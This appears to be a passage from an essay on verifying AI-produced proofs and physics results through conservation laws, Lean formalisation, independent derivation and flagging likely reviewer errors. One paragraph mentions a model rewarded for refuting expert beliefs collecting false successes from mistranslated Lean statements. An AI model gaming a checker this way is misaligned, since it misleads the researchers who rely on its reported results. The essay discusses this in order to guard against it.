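Calculating a quantity that can't change is often the quickest way to check an answer without relying on intuition. The disc in the wheel problem, for example, has a radius of 0.3 m and initially spins at 30 radians per second, so its angular momentum about the landing point is ½ × 0.3² × 30 = 1.35 m²/s per kilogram. If it rolled away at 4 m/s on a rough floor, it would have an angular momentum of 0.6 from its spin and 1.2 from its forward motion. The total of 1.8 is a third too high, so a claim that it rolls at 4 m/s is false, even if the argument about friction sounds convincing. At 3 m/s, the two parts are 0.45 and 0.9, which add up to the correct 1.35.

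A wrong answer can also satisfy a conservation law. A disc moving at 3.6 m/s and spinning at 6 radians per second would have the right angular momentum, but its rim would turn at only 1.8 m/s relative to the axle, so it would be sliding, not rolling. A conservation law can therefore rule an answer out, but it can't confirm one unless the other conditions leave only one possibility. Combining several tests, as the physicists did with the gluon formula, makes a wrong answer less likely to pass.

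These tests work only if the reviewer applies the law correctly. More than half of Singh's professors thought of a conservation law, but none managed to use it. The old argument that the gluon amplitudes vanish also relied on a constraint, but it left out a condition. A model could supply the reference point or the missing condition, and a person could check it in a few minutes. This division of labour seems promising for physics, but the evidence comes from individual cases, and nobody has measured how many expert errors it catches.

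### Formal proof

Formal proof gives the strongest guarantee against errors in reasoning, because no step depends on what a reviewer finds plausible. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes what a reader should still check. A proof may contain a placeholder called "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof, or it may assume extra axioms. The ten main files of OpenAI's August release have no placeholders and use only Lean's three standard axioms. The statement could still be mistranslated into Lean, in which case the file would prove a different theorem from the one in the title.

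Such mistakes can turn a true claim into a false one. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. If someone wrote down the obvious rule that (a − b) + b = a for all natural numbers, Lean would accept a refutation, since (2 − 3) + 3 = 3, not 2. A model rewarded for refuting expert beliefs could collect many such false successes. 梦晨 mentions an audit of five widely used sets of Lean problems that reported 4,833 findings, including false statements, statements with no real content and unreliable axioms, all of which had passed the machine's checks.

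People can reduce the risk by writing the formal statement before the model starts, and by proving a few simple facts about the definitions the statement uses. For Connes's conjecture, they might prove that the code's version of property (T) holds for a group known to have it and fails for one known to lack it. Checking a page of definitions is much easier than checking 37,000 lines of proof, but it still takes someone who knows the field.

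Formal proof is also less developed in physics. When OpenAI announced a proof of the gluon formula, the mathematician David Michael Roberts said in the *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026), a record of Lean users' discussions, that a Lean version would need much more than Lean's standard library contained. To check a physical claim this way, someone first has to express the theory in Lean, and they could introduce a misconception in doing so.

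### Independent derivation

A second derivation can expose an error in either the reasoning or the statement, because two people who start from the original question are unlikely to misread it in the same way. Zhou's result settled Connes's conjecture without relying on OpenAI's code, which further checking of that code could not have done. Alon and colleagues did something similar for the unit distance conjecture, though they started from the model's proof, which they turned into a short version that people had verified.

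Zhou's counterexample and OpenAI's are only partly independent, because they exploit the same general principle and models from the same company helped to find both. If the principle had contained a subtle mistake, both might have repeated it. Zhou personally reorganised and checked the proof and used Lean for selected parts, which makes a shared mistake unlikely. Asking one model to solve a problem twice gives much less protection. In the policy experiment, a majority vote over ten repetitions barely improved the models' scores on counterintuitive cases.

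For a problem like the wheel, the best second derivation uses a different kind of argument from the first. Following the forces step by step and applying conservation of angular momentum are prone to different mistakes, so if both give the same final speed, a shared error is unlikely.

### Flagging the reviewers' likely mistakes

All these checks take more effort than asking a reviewer for an opinion, so nobody will apply them to every claim. A model that could predict experts' errors would show which claims to check.

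Suppose the five-member panel judges 1,000 answers, and 100 of the problems are misleading. The panel will make about 52 mistakes on the ordinary problems and 94 on the misleading ones, for a total of 146. A model flags 80% of the misleading problems and 5% of the others, 125 in all, and the researchers check these with a method that never fails. About 68 of the panel's mistakes remain. If the researchers had picked 125 problems at random, about 128 would have remained.

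The benefit shrinks if misleading problems are rare. If only ten of the thousand problems were misleading, the panel would make about 67 mistakes, and checking the 58 problems the model flags would remove about ten of them.

This remedy has the least evidence. Models have been poor at predicting which questions students find hard, and the experiments on forecasting have not tested whether models can predict experts' mistakes. A laboratory that already collects reviewers' verdicts could use its records to ask a model which problems the reviewers probably got wrong. It could then check those problems, and an equal number chosen at random, by formal proof or independent derivation. The model's flags would be useful only if reviewers had made more mistakes on the flagged problems than on the random ones.
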